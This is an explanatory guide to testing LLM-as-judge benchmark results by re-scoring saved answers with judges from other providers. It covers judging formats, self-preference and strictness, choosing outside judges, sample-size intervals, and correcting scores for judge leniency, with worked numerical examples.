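# Checking AI evaluation results with judge models from several providers

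## What a judge model does and what a second judge can test

A language model is a computer program that writes text in reply to text. Researchers measure how well a model does a task by running it on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the replies. A script can score a multiple-choice exam by comparing letters, but it can't grade a medical consultation or a reply to a person in crisis. Designers of such benchmarks therefore usually give the scoring to a second language model, called the judge model. The model it scores is called the candidate. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) call the use of judge models the dominant way of evaluating language models.

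The companies that train the candidates, here called providers, also train most of the judges, so a judge often scores its own provider's models and sometimes its own answers. In *PanCanBench*, for instance, Zhao, Damle and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5 to grade 22 models, including GPT-5 itself, on their answers to questions from pancreatic cancer patients and their families. To test such a result, a researcher can re-score the saved answers with a judge from another provider and compare the two sets of scores. Both judges score the same answers, so any difference comes from the judging.

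### One item from question to score

*KWBench* (Maloo, 2026) contains 223 tasks from professional life, and one of them shows every step. The candidate plays a manager. A senior engineer is technically strong but drives colleagues away, has sued a former employer, and is the only person who understands several critical systems. The personnel department has approved a performance improvement plan, a formal document that sets goals for an employee. The candidate reads a case file and drafts the goals.

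All 16 candidates in the study wrote a conventional plan. They asked the engineer to ship certain features, fix certain bugs, take part constructively in code reviews and communicate professionally.

The candidates never saw the rubric, the list of criteria for a good answer. Its premise is that the engineer will probably go to court, so the plan has to withstand a lawyer's scrutiny. Five criteria are mandatory. Every goal must depend on the engineer alone and have an objective yes-or-no outcome. The plan must also make documentation of the critical systems a primary goal, acknowledge the risk of a lawsuit, and avoid peer reviews that the engineer could call biased. Ten optional criteria reward further detail, such as weekly check-ins.

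The judge then compares the answer with each criterion and returns pass or fail. A goal about code reviews depends on colleagues, so the first criterion fails. "Professional communication" is a matter of opinion, so the second fails. KWBench gives the whole task a zero if any mandatory criterion fails, and all 16 candidates scored zero on this one. Maloo estimates that the same answers would have scored 40 to 60% without that rule. The benchmark score is the average over all 223 tasks, and the best candidate reached 22.6%.

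Scores are calculated arithmetically from the judge's verdicts, so a more generous judge could turn some zeros in such a benchmark into respectable marks by passing one borderline criterion. The premise about the lawsuit, however, is part of the rubric, and a second judge with the same rubric uses that premise without checking it. Re-scoring therefore tests how a judge applied the criteria, not whether they were the right ones.

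### Why open-ended tasks need a judge

The older alternative is to compare each answer with a stored correct one. This fails in medical consultation because, as *MedRealMM* (2026) points out, several clinically appropriate replies may exist for the same case. Even for short factual answers, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) found in *Replacing Judges with Juries* that exact matching penalised their own company's models for British and Canadian spelling and date conventions.

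Omissions are even harder for a script to detect, because they leave no wrong sentence to find. In *MA-Bench*, Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues (2026) asked twenty models to write military planning briefs and graded the briefs against 1,257 expert requirements. About 60% of the failures on required content were outright omissions.

Scoring with a judge instead of a script can change how models rank. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) scored twelve models on the same 406 questions about Indian financial regulation, once by string matching and once with a judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked tenth by string matching and first with the judge. Which ranking to use depends on the purpose. A company that feeds model output straight into compliance software needs the strict string match, while the judge is more useful to someone who wants to know which model is right in substance.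 Many benchmarks combine the two methods. In *Omni-Workspace* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a script checks file types, required fields and numerical results, and a judge checks the requirements that depend on meaning.

### The three judging formats

In the first format, the judge reads one answer and gives it a score or a label. This takes only one verdict per answer. But the meaning of a 7 out of 10 depends on the judge's standard of quality, and another judge may apply a different one. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) warned in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that absolute scores would probably shift more than comparisons when the judge changes.

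The second format is pairwise comparison. The judge reads a question with two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie, and the researcher turns the verdicts into win rates or a ranking. The order of the answers can affect the verdict. When Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of very similar answers in both orders, its verdict stayed consistent in only 65% of cases. Their remedy, still common, is to ask twice with the order swapped and count a win only if the same answer wins both times. The number of pairs also grows quickly, from 36 for nine candidates to 300 for 25. A win rate describes a candidate only relative to its opponents, so a candidate can win most of its comparisons and still give poor answers.

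The third format is the rubric, as in the KWBench task, which replaces one broad verdict with many narrow ones. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) uses rubrics to score replies to people who disclose suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Clinicians gave each criterion a weight from 1 to 20, and the score is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. If a rubric had three criteria with weights 20, 10 and 5, an answer that met the first and last would score 25/35, or 71%. MA-Bench also lists specific mistakes and subtracts points for each one in a brief, so a bad enough brief can score below zero.

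A rubric limits a judge's discretion but does not remove it. On the DistressBench criteria about recognising a crisis, clinicians gave the same verdict only 75.1% of the time. The guidelines did not specify whether a reply must name the danger or may act on it without naming it. Two judges can disagree on such a criterion and both have defensible readings.

A reference solution can accompany any of these formats. It helps most where the judge might not know the right answer.

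### Why one judge is not enough

One judge may be stricter than another. *BenchBrowser* (2026) tests a search tool for benchmark items. In that test, GPT-5-mini marked about 57% of the retrieved items as relevant and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite marked about 49%, although the two largely agreed on which items were more relevant.

A judge model may also be wrong. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 accepted incorrect solutions to mathematics problems in 14 of 20 trials, including problems it could solve when asked separately. Giving it a reference solution reduced the failures to 3. Those figures describe a model from 2023, but *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* reports a similar weakness more recently. In a hand check of 28 items, every error the judge made was to give credit for sound working that ended in a wrong answer.

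A judge model may also favor models from its own provider. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) reports that the apparent safety ranking of four models changed when each model's score excluded the judge from its own provider. Re-scoring with a second judge can also show that such bias is small. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, GPT-5.4 was both judge and candidate. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 re-graded the stored outputs and agreed with 99.6% of the verdicts. GPT-5.4 came first under both judges, and its own judging had raised its score by only 0.22 percentage points. This is strong evidence that GPT-5.4 barely favored itself in that audit, but it carries over poorly to essays or advice, because the audit includes formats such as true-or-false questions, which leave little room for a judge's taste.

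Running the same judge again measures the randomness in its verdicts but does not reveal a stable bias, which recurs in every run. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges and found two, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B, that gave almost identical verdicts from run to run while clearly favouring answers in a particular position.

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues reported that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. GPT-4 became the usual single judge and was still the default in 2024, when Verga and colleagues proposed replacing it with a panel of smaller models from different providers. Li and colleagues had already combined judges in 2023, using large models and pairwise comparisons, but Verga and colleagues made the mix of model families central to their design. By 2026, benchmark papers commonly used a lighter version, with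 one main judge and a re-score by a judge from another provider. *ScopeBench* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) covers this check in a separate appendix, "Cross-Provider Judge Robustness". The check was warranted because GPT-5.5 both wrote the test statements and judged the replies in a comparison that included OpenAI models.

### Levels, orders and effects

Papers that add a re-score often call their results "robust", but the word means little until the reader knows which result was tested. Benchmark papers draw three kinds of conclusions. A level is a claim about how high a score is, such as "the model passes 70% of cases". An order is a claim about which candidate does better, such as "A beats B". An effect is a claim about what a change does, such as "the new prompt reduces flattery".

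Score levels are the most sensitive to a change of judge, as DistressBench illustrates. Its main scores come from a panel of three judges, and Rein and colleagues re-scored 17,950 saved replies with a second panel that shared no judges with the first. The median candidate's score fell from 71.4% to 66.6%, but the top five candidates stayed in the same order and no candidate moved more than two places. A hospital choosing the best candidate would have picked the same one under either panel, but one that required a score of 70% would have accepted the median candidate under the first panel and rejected it under the second.

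A second judge can show that a score's level depends on which judge assigned it, but showing which level is correct requires an outside standard such as human ratings. Two judges can also give similar totals while disagreeing on the components. In *MMDeepResearch-Bench* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 scored the same research reports, and their overall means were 36.76 and 37.06. GPT-5.2 scored one component 16 points lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro did and another 11 points higher, and the differences nearly cancelled in the overall mean.

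When the result is a ranking, the re-score tests whether a second judge produces the same order. Researchers usually report a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and near 0 when they are unrelated. A second provider's judge reproduced the MA-Bench ranking with a correlation of 0.94. Such agreement is common in benchmark papers but not guaranteed. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, tested the practice on 4,000 pairs of answers that people had already voted on. Each of five judges ranked the same nine candidates. Two judges each reversed only 2 of the 36 pairs of candidates relative to the human ranking, while GPT-6 Luna reversed 15. Luna ran with its reasoning switched off, which may partly explain its poor result.

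In Han and Kim's data, the human votes had a clear winner for 23 pairs of candidates. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which come from different providers, agreed with each other on all 23 pairs and with the voters on 22, so both made the same mistake on the remaining pair. Luna reached a clear conclusion on 14 pairs and matched the voters on 7 of them. Requiring a second judge to agree removed most of Luna's wrong conclusions. Disagreement is therefore a useful sign that at least one judge is unreliable, but judges can also agree on a wrong answer.

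The gaps in a ranking also need to be wide enough to be meaningful, because a swap between tied candidates is uninformative. *Pander Score* (2026), which measures how far models defer to a user's opinions, handles this well. It substituted a judge from a third model family and checked whether any statistically significant ordering reversed. None did, although some pairs were no longer significantly different.

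A judge's uniform strictness changes score levels but not effects, which are differences between two conditions scored by the same judge. If a judge takes five points off every answer, the scores before and after a new prompt both fall by five and the difference stays the same. The strictness no longer cancels if the judge treats the two conditions differently. For example, if a prompt against flattery makes a candidate blunter, one judge may count the bluntness as honesty and another as rudeness, so they could disagree about whether the prompt helped. A second judge is most informative here when it re-scores the answers from both conditions and the researcher compares the difference each judge finds.

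*MedEvoEval* (2026), a test of simulated doctors, comes close to this design. It used two further judges, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen-Max, to score 2,520 saved outputs. With both judges, the mean score still rose across the four conditions, and the four candidate models kept their order. Only DeepSeek-V3.2 was an outside judge, meaning that its provider had no candidate in the comparison. Qwen-Max's provider had two of the four candidates, so its scores are weaker evidence for that order.

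A paper may test some of its conclusions more thoroughly than others. *ReFigBench* (2026), on the reconstruction of scientific figures, ran GPT-5.4 three times over 10,000 outputs and checked scores, rankings and the effects of different workflows separately. It then used Qwen3.6-27B, from a model family with no candidate in the comparison, to test whether the ranking held. Three runs of one judge cannot show whether a workflow effect would hold under a different judge, because testing that requires the outside judge to score outputs from both workflows.

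## Choosing the judges and re-scoring the saved answers

A re-score takes six steps. The first few come before anyone sees a new score, because a researcher who picks the judges or the exclusion rules afterwards can bias the result without meaning to. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) cites work by Baumann and colleagues, who re-ran studies that used language models to label data. When they varied the model and the prompt, 31% of the hypotheses they tested led to wrong conclusions. Someone who chose the set-up on purpose could have reversed the sign of 68% of the statistically significant effects.

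### Step 1: Write down the conclusion under test

If a benchmark reports that candidate A beats candidate B by four points, the researcher writes a plan that states this claim, the number that will test it (the average difference between the two candidates' scores on the same items) and the result that would count against it. One reasonable rule is that an outside judge contradicts the claim if its scores put B ahead and the 95% confidence interval, the range of gaps compatible with the data, excludes zero. If the interval includes zero, the result is undecided. The plan should say so in advance, so that an undecided result isn't later counted as a confirmation. For a claim about a single candidate's score, the plan sets a tolerance instead, for example that no outside judge may put a reported 70% below 65%.

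In *LLM Judges as Raters*, a study of 12 judge models and 2,377 student essays, Sunkavalli (2026) fixed the hypotheses, decision rules and exclusion rules before the main data collection. One hypothesis was that correcting for strictness would change which judges agree best with human graders. Twelve judges make 66 pairs, so some pairs will reverse order by chance, and such a reversal could be mistaken for a finding. The test therefore set a threshold of 0.107 on the agreement scale, the largest reversal that chance alone could produce. The largest observed reversal was 0.029, so Sunkavalli reported that the hypothesis had failed.

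### Step 2: Freeze the answers

Every judge has to score the saved answers, because a model usually words its answer differently each time it runs.

The researcher should save the exact text given to the judge, which may differ from what the candidate wrote. *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source tool for running interchangeable judges over stored answers. The tool has settings that shorten long answers and remove a candidate's visible reasoning before judging, so two judges run with different settings receive different texts.

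When a candidate answers each item several times, both judges must score the same attempts. *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, a benchmark of 522 questions about images and videos, uses Claude Opus 5 as its main judge. The leaderboard averages three attempts per question, but the comparison of judges uses only one. Claude Opus 5 is also a candidate, and it scored its own answers at 30.5% on the leaderboard and 31.5% on the single attempt. GPT-5.6 Terra, a second judge, scored that single attempt at 30.0%. The judges therefore differed by 1.5 points on the same answers, but comparing GPT-5.6 Terra's score with the leaderboard would suggest a difference of only half a point.

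### Step 3: Give every pair of candidates an outside judge

Suppose the candidates come from three providers, A, B and C. The table shows which judges are outside judges for each comparison.

| Comparison | Judge from A | Judge from B | Judge from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's candidate against B's | involved | involved | outside |
| A's candidate against C's | involved | outside | involved |
| B's candidate against C's | outside | involved | involved |

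With judges from A and B only, the last column disappears and the comparison between A's candidate and B's has no outside judge. If A's judge rates A's candidate higher and B's judge rates B's higher, the researcher cannot tell whether the judges are biased toward their own providers' models or disagree for other reasons. Adding a judge from C gives this comparison a score from a provider with no candidate in it.

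Judges from all four providers give each pair of candidates two outside judges, so the researcher may notice a mistake by one of them. A single judge from the fourth provider, D, would also be outside all three comparisons, but every result would then depend on that model's preferences, and the researcher couldn't tell whether the other providers' judges favour their own candidates. A judge is outside a comparison only if its provider made neither candidate. OpenAI made both GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-6 Astra, so Terra is not an outside judge for Astra.

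Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, re-graded answers from five of their 25 candidates with judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. When GPT-6 Astra is compared with Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5 is the only judge from a company that made neither candidate, and it scored GPT-6 Astra 11.1 points higher. Any comparison with the fifth candidate, GLM-5.3 Flash from Zhipu, has two such judges.

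Leftover budget is usually better spent on another judge than on asking the same judge again. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, gives an example using a coefficient from 0 to 1 that measures how well a ranking of answers would carry over to other acceptable judges, prompts and runs. The coefficient is 0.74 for one call to one judge, 0.78 for five calls to that judge, and 0.87 for one call to each of three judges. Kishore simulated the data and built in more disagreement between judges than between runs, so the figures show how the calculation works and do not describe real judges. Repeat calls help more if a judge's verdicts vary a lot from run to run.

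### Step 4: Pilot each judge

Some models can't be used as judges for a particular task because they refuse to grade answers about self-harm or weapons, reply in a format that the scoring script cannot read, or call almost every comparison a tie. A short pilot reveals these problems before they affect the results. It should cover every topic and candidate, because refusals tend to cluster in some of them. If a judge handles 60 randomly chosen answers without a failure, its true failure rate is probably below 5%.

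The plan needs to include the rules for excluding a judge before the pilot begins. These rules should concern the form of the judge's output, because excluding judges for disagreeing with the majority would inflate agreement. A workable rule might exclude a judge if more than 5% of its replies are still unreadable after two retries, or if it declares far more ties than the other judges do on the same pairs. The tie limit is relative to the other judges because many ties are correct when two candidates are almost equal.

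Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, applied such rules in a study of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They had planned to use five model families, each as both judge and candidate. As a judge, Falcon 40B called 88.5% of comparisons ties, against an average of 3.4% for the other four families. As a candidate, it won almost no support from any judge. Awuni and colleagues dropped it under criteria they had set before calculating their main result, but also reported the results with Falcon included as a sensitivity check. A judge that calls most comparisons ties adds little information and also pulls average win rates toward 50%, which makes a clear lead look weaker. For example, if two judges each give a candidate a 60% win rate and a third calls everything a tie, the average falls to 56.7% when ties count as half a win.

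Excluding a judge can also leave a pair of candidates without an outside judge, so the plan should name a reserve judge for each place on the panel.

Even a judge that passes the pilot will produce some replies the script can't read. Guo and colleagues request the verdict again a limited number of times, then record a grading failure if the reply is still unreadable. Recording a zero instead would lower the candidate's score because of the judge's error. With 5% of replies unreadable, a score of 70% would drop to 66.5%.

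Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, describe a worse case from their own experiment. They had pairs of judges debate which of two answers was better. When the script could not read a judge's first verdict, it entered a vote for answer A and kept no record that it had. For one pair of judges, accuracy rose by 31.7 percentage points between the first round and the final decision. The debate may have improved the judgments, or readable votes may simply have replaced the automatic ones. Yang and colleagues could not tell which without rerunning the experiment.

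For their main comparisons between judges, they used only the items on which both judges had returned a readable verdict. This keeps one judge's failures from being counted as disagreements. The number of dropped items still needs reporting, because if a judge refuses all the questions about self-harm, the remaining items no longer represent the benchmark.

### Step 5: Change nothing but the judge

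Every judge gets the same rubric, reference answers, instructions and scoring scale. Otherwise a difference in scores may come from the instructions.

The benchmark's designers probably refined the prompt on their own judge, so it may suit that judge best. Writing a second version of the prompt and giving both versions to every judge addresses this problem. Kishore advises varying only features that have no bearing on quality, such as the order of the descriptions or the requested output format, because adding a criterion would change what is being measured.

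The prompt should not name the candidates. Some answers reveal their origin, for instance by opening with the model's name. The researcher should mask such phrases before freezing the answers, so that all judges read the same text.

In pairwise comparison, each judge sees every pair in both orders. Awuni and colleagues give a candidate 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, then average the two orders, so a judge that always picks the first answer gives both candidates 0.5. The script has to match each verdict to the right candidate, since "A" means a different candidate after the swap. Using both orders doubles the number of verdicts, and the study needed 9,312 (194 prompts × 6 pairs of families × 2 orders × 4 judges).

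The judges' verdicts also have to take the same form. Some providers' interfaces report the probability of each verdict, while others return only the verdict's text. AlpacaEval, a widely used pairwise benchmark, was designed for the first kind and weights each verdict by its probability. Suppose one judge gives candidate A a 55% probability of being better on every item, and another judge replies "A" on every item. A's win rate is 55% with the first judge and 100% with the second, although both judges favor A on every item.

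Verdict probabilities are worth collecting when all the judges supply them. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows that using them removes the randomness of drawing a single reply, provided the model answers without writing out its reasoning first. Some methods require them. The method in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) uses each judge's probabilities to flag individual panel decisions that are likely to be wrong, so it cannot include a judge that returns only a label.

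For a mixed panel, the simplest solution is to convert every judge's output to plain labels and keep the probabilities for a secondary analysis. However, plain labels don't distinguish a narrow preference from a strong one. JudgeArena keeps some of that information by having every judge score both answers from 0 to 10, which any judge can do, and converting the difference into a probability with a fixed formula. Scores of 10 and 9 become a 57% preference for the first answer, and scores of 10 and 1 become 94%. These percentages depend on the formula, so JudgeArena's results are not comparable with the published AlpacaEval leaderboard.

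### Step 6: Record the judge's exact version and settings

A provider can later point a model's public name to a different version, which may score the same answers differently. The record should contain the full version identifier, the dates of use, the temperature (which controls how random the replies are), the amount of reasoning allowed and the maximum reply length. Guo and colleagues publish most of this in a table for both candidates and judges. The record should also show which settings were left at the provider's default.

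To detect whether a provider had altered a model without notice, Sunkavalli also had every judge score the same 12 essays at the start of the data collection, when the date changed and at the end. Between the Portuguese and English halves of the study, the provider withdrew access to Claude Sonnet 4, which the check caught when all 12 requests failed. Sunkavalli kept the model's Portuguese scores and, as the plan required, did not replace it for the English half.

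Providers eventually withdraw closed models. Lushtaku and colleagues point out that OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o, the original judge for the multilingual benchmark m-Arena-Hard, so nobody will be able to reproduce the original scores exactly. Including at least one open-weight judge guards against this, because researchers can store a copy of the model.

### Re-scoring everything or a sample

Re-scoring a sample of the saved answers is enough to check a wide gap between two candidates. Checking a leaderboard with many close scores, or a claim about a small subgroup of items, may require re-scoring every answer. The sample should be random, and every judge should score every selected candidate on the same items.

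The first judge's saved scores are enough to calculate the sample size. For each item, subtract candidate B's score from candidate A's. If A scored 80 and B scored 60, the difference is 20. Miller's formula for the standard error, which measures how much the average difference would vary from one sample of items to another, is the standard deviation of these differences divided by the square root of the number of items. With a standard deviation of 30 points and 250 items:

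30 / √250 ≈ 1.9 points

The 95% interval is the measured gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 3.7 points. It would clearly exclude zero for a gap of six points but not for a gap of two. Halving the interval takes four times as many items, because precision grows with the square root of the sample size. The interval is plus or minus 5.9 points with 100 items and 1.9 points with 1,000.

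Working with differences narrows the interval because candidates tend to score low on the same items. Suppose each candidate's scores have a standard deviation of 30 and the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.5. The differences then also have a standard deviation of 30, and the interval is the 3.7 points given above. Comparing the two averages as if they came from separate sets of items would give 5.3 points.

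The formula assumes the items are independent. If the 250 items are 50 patient cases with five questions each, and the answers within a case succeed or fail together, the study has only 50 independent observations and the interval widens to 8.3 points. Miller found that on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the correct standard error was about three times the one that assumes independence.

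Subtracting the first judge's difference between A and B from the second judge's, item by item, tests whether the two judges disagree about the gap. The same formula then gives an interval for the change. Checking whether each judge's own interval includes zero does not test for disagreement. If both intervals are plus or minus 3.7, a gap of 4.0 is significant and a gap of 3.5 is not, even though the two judges almost agree.

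None of these intervals covers the variation from the choice of judge or prompt. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines* explains that adding items does not reduce this variation, however many are added. So ten thousand items scored by one judge would only give a precise estimate of that judge's opinion. The variation can be large, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an estimate by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. If that applied here, the true interval would be between 6.2 and 9.3 points instead of 3.7.

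Some studies sample candidates instead of items, which is riskier. Guo and colleagues re-graded five candidates, found the same order under all three judges, and concluded that none of their findings about order depends on the judge. But most of the five were far apart, and they did not include the models in second and third place on the leaderboard, GPT-6.1 Sol (46.6%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (44.6%). The main judge comes from Anthropic, which also makes Claude, so it is not an outside judge for that pair. Google's judge is an outside judge for them, but it never scored them. A sample of candidates should include the closest rivals, since a change of judge is most likely to reverse their order.

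In *GIM*, Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026) used five judges to re-score every answer from 53 model configurations on 820 reasoning problems. They wanted to estimate each judge's general leniency precisely enough for later researchers to subtract it. Another researcher can now score a model with any one of the five judges and expect its rank to be within about three places of its rank under the full panel. This method works only for those five judges. It also corrects each judge by the same amount for every candidate, so it would not remove a judge's preference for models from its own provider.

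### What a re-score costs

Judging short chat answers costs very little. In tests by Lushtaku and colleagues, 1,000 verdicts cost between $0.25 with Gemma 4 31B and $4.16 with the largest Qwen3.5 model. Three candidates make three pairs, so having three judges compare each pair in both orders on 250 items requires 4,500 verdicts, or roughly $1 to $19. The cheapest judge also tied for the closest agreement with human votes, so a more expensive judge isn't necessarily better.

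Long answers and rubrics with many criteria cost more to score. In GIM, generating five answers to every problem takes about 56 million tokens (the word fragments by which providers charge) per configuration, and scoring them with one judge takes about 20 million. Scoring saved answers with another judge therefore uses roughly a quarter of the tokens of a complete new run. At that rate, five judges would use about 100 million tokens, more than generating the answers, so it helps to score only a sample of the items.

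### What to publish

A reader who wants to check a re-score needs the following:

- Each candidate's score from each judge in its own column, with the gaps and their intervals. An average over the judges hides the pairs on which they differ.
- The complete judge prompt, the rubric and any reference answers.
- The version, dates of use and settings of every judge.
- The number of items sent to each judge, and how many ended in a readable verdict, a refusal or a tie, together with the rule for handling each case.
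- For pairwise comparisons, how often the verdict changed when the order did.
- The judges' raw replies, so that others can repeat the scoring with a different rule.
- The original plan, all departures from it, and the results with any excluded judge put back in.

A rank correlation can hide how much judges disagree about the gap between two models. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* reports a perfect rank correlation between all three judges, but its per-judge table shows Claude Fable 5 leading Claude Opus 5 by 2.3 points with Anthropic's judge, 1.3 with Google's and 0.2 with OpenAI's. The benchmark has 522 questions, so a 0.2-point lead is a single question.

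Copyright or the need to keep test items secret may prevent a researcher from publishing the answers. Sunkavalli could not publish the English essays because their licence forbids redistribution. The published data instead list the scores by each essay's official number, and a script checks that the reader has obtained the right file from the original source.

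## Separating a judge's strictness from the direction of an effect

When two judges score the same answers differently, one may be stricter, or the two may disagree about particular candidates. Both cases can produce the same overall averages, so a researcher has to compare the scores candidate by candidate to tell the two cases apart.

### The four parts of a score

A simple model splits the score that a judge gives a candidate into four parts:

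score = candidate quality + judge strictness + judge-by-candidate interaction + noise

Candidate quality is the same whichever judge scores it. Judge strictness is one number per judge, negative for a strict judge and positive for a lenient one, and it applies equally to every candidate. The interaction is the amount a judge adds or subtracts for a particular candidate. For example, a judge that rewards long answers has a positive interaction with a candidate that writes them. Noise is the part of a score that changes when the same judge scores the same answers again.

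Now let one judge score candidates A and B, and subtract:

score of A − score of B = difference in quality + difference in interaction + difference in noise

Subtracting B's score from A's cancels the judge's strictness, which is the same in both scores. The interaction does not cancel because it has a separate value for each candidate. The same subtraction works for an effect, with "after" and "before" in place of A and B.

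The scores alone do not determine the zero point of the strictness scale. Adding five points to every candidate's quality and subtracting five from the term for each judge's strictness leaves every score unchanged, so researchers have to choose a reference. Patel and colleagues made the judges' terms add up to zero, so each judge is strict or lenient relative to the panel. Sunkavalli measured strictness relative to human scores. Switching to the average judge as the reference did not change the order of the judges or the distance between the strictest and the most lenient.

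### An invented example

The scores in this table are invented. Candidates A, B and C come from providers P, Q and R, and each provider also supplies one judge.

| Judge | A | B | C | Judge's average | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 78 | 68 | 62 | 69.3 | 10 |
| Q | 64 | 63 | 54 | 60.3 | 1 |
| R | 74 | 70 | 67 | 70.3 | 4 |

All three judges rank the candidates in the order A, B, C. Judge Q is stricter than the other two, and its average score is nine or ten points lower than theirs. With a pass mark of 65, no candidate passes under Q and all three pass under R. The choice of judge therefore affects which candidates pass but not how they rank.

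If the judges differed only in strictness, the gap between A and B would be the same in every row. It is 10, 1 or 4 points, so the judges must also differ in interaction or noise. To see where, predict each score from the averages and look at what remains. Candidate A averages 72, judge P averages 69.3 and the whole table averages 66.7. Without any interaction or noise, judge P would give A 69.3 + 72 − 66.7 = 74.7 points. The actual score is 78, which leaves 3.3 points unexplained. The same calculation for every cell gives:

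| Judge | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | +3.3 | −1.7 | −1.7 |
| Q | −1.7 | +2.3 | −0.7 |
| R | −1.7 | −0.7 | +2.3 |

These remainders contain no strictness, because the calculation subtracts each judge's average. They mix interaction with noise, and one score per cell cannot separate them. Having each judge score the answers several times would show how much of a remainder recurs. Here the positive remainders all fall on the candidate from the judge's own provider, as they would if judges favored their own provider.

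The remainders also show that the order of A and B is fragile. A leads B by five points on average, but judge Q's remainders reduce that lead by four points, to one. If Q had given B two more points, B would have come out ahead with that judge. A careful report would state that A leads B with all three judges, by between 1 and 10 points, and that the lead is 4 points with R, the only outside judge for this pair.

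### How much judges differ in strictness

Judges can differ greatly in strictness. In Sunkavalli's audit, twelve judges each scored the same 977 practice essays for the ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. On average, Llama 3.3 70B scored them 30 points above the human markers and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points below, a spread of 219 points. The other ten judges fell in between, and all were stricter than the humans.

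Trained human raters differ far less than the judges do. Two raters had scored each of the study's English essays, and their averages differed by at most 1% of the score range, while the judges' averages on those essays spanned 15 to 33% of it. This comparison slightly exaggerates the difference, because the highest and lowest of eleven averages will usually be further apart than two averages are. Sunkavalli therefore also compared standard deviations, and the standard deviation for the judges was still 8 to 15 times that for the raters.

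A judge's correlation with human scores doesn't measure its strictness, because adding a constant to all of the judge's scores leaves the correlation unchanged. Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both had a correlation of 0.53 with the human scores on the Brazilian essays, but Llama 4 Maverick scored 40 points below the humans and Sonnet 4.6 scored 189 points below.

Patel and colleagues found a smaller range on their reasoning problems, where the judges' average scores differed by up to 8.2 percentage points. Most of those problems have rubrics with narrow criteria, which probably leave a judge less room to apply its own standard than an essay mark does. But the two studies differ in many other ways, so the rubrics may not be the main reason.

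A judge's provider does not help to predict its strictness. On the reasoning problems, two Google models differed widely: Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient of the five judges, and Gemini 3.5 Flash was the second strictest. A model's strictness can also change from task to task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the strictest judge on the Brazilian essays but only the sixth strictest of eleven on the English essays. Llama 3.3 70B was slightly lenient in Portuguese but scored the English essays lower than the human raters did, by 19% of the scoring range.

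A judge's strictness can depend even on the form of the rubric. The Brazilian rubric asks for five separate scores, which add up to the total. When Sunkavalli asked for a single overall score on the same essays, some judges became much stricter and others more lenient, with shifts of up to 0.79 standard deviations of the human scores. Rewording the rubric mostly preserved the judges' order of strictness in Portuguese (a rank correlation of 0.89) but preserved it much less in English (0.56). A researcher who wants to correct for a judge's strictness therefore has to measure it on the same task with the same rubric, rather than take a figure from another study.

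### Correcting scores for strictness

Patel and colleagues built such a correction into their leaderboard. They first convert each score p, a fraction between 0 and 1, to the logit scale with the formula ln(p / (1 − p)). This turns 50% into 0, 90% into 2.2 and 10% into −2.2. Their model for the converted score y is:

y = a(θ − b) + γ + ε

Here θ is the candidate's ability, b is the difficulty of the problem, and a measures how sharply the problem separates strong candidates from weak ones. The judge's leniency is γ, and ε is whatever the other terms don't explain. If the same judge scores two candidates on the same problem, subtracting one equation from the other removes γ, as in the simple model.

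They estimated all the terms together from 203,800 scores. The table gives each judge's leniency and the average error in a candidate's estimated ability when only that judge scores.

| Judge | Leniency γ | Error without the correction | Error with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | +0.560 | +0.356 | +0.043 |
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.485 | +0.317 | +0.045 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | −0.208 | −0.180 | −0.064 |
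| Gemini 3.5 Flash | −0.296 | −0.151 | +0.015 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.541 | −0.354 | −0.051 |

The judges differ a lot in strictness but rank the candidates in nearly the same order. The most lenient and the strictest judge are 1.10 logits apart, about a third of the distance between the best and the worst candidate on the leaderboard. When Patel and colleagues repeated the analysis separately for each judge, the resulting rankings had an average rank correlation of 0.996. No candidate moved by more than five places. Claude Opus 4.7 moved five, ranking 8th with Gemma 4 31B as judge and 13th with GPT-5.4 Mini or Claude Haiku 4.5.

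The separate rankings, not the equation, support that conclusion. The equation has no judge-by-candidate term, so any interaction between judge and candidate ends up in ε, where it looks like noise.

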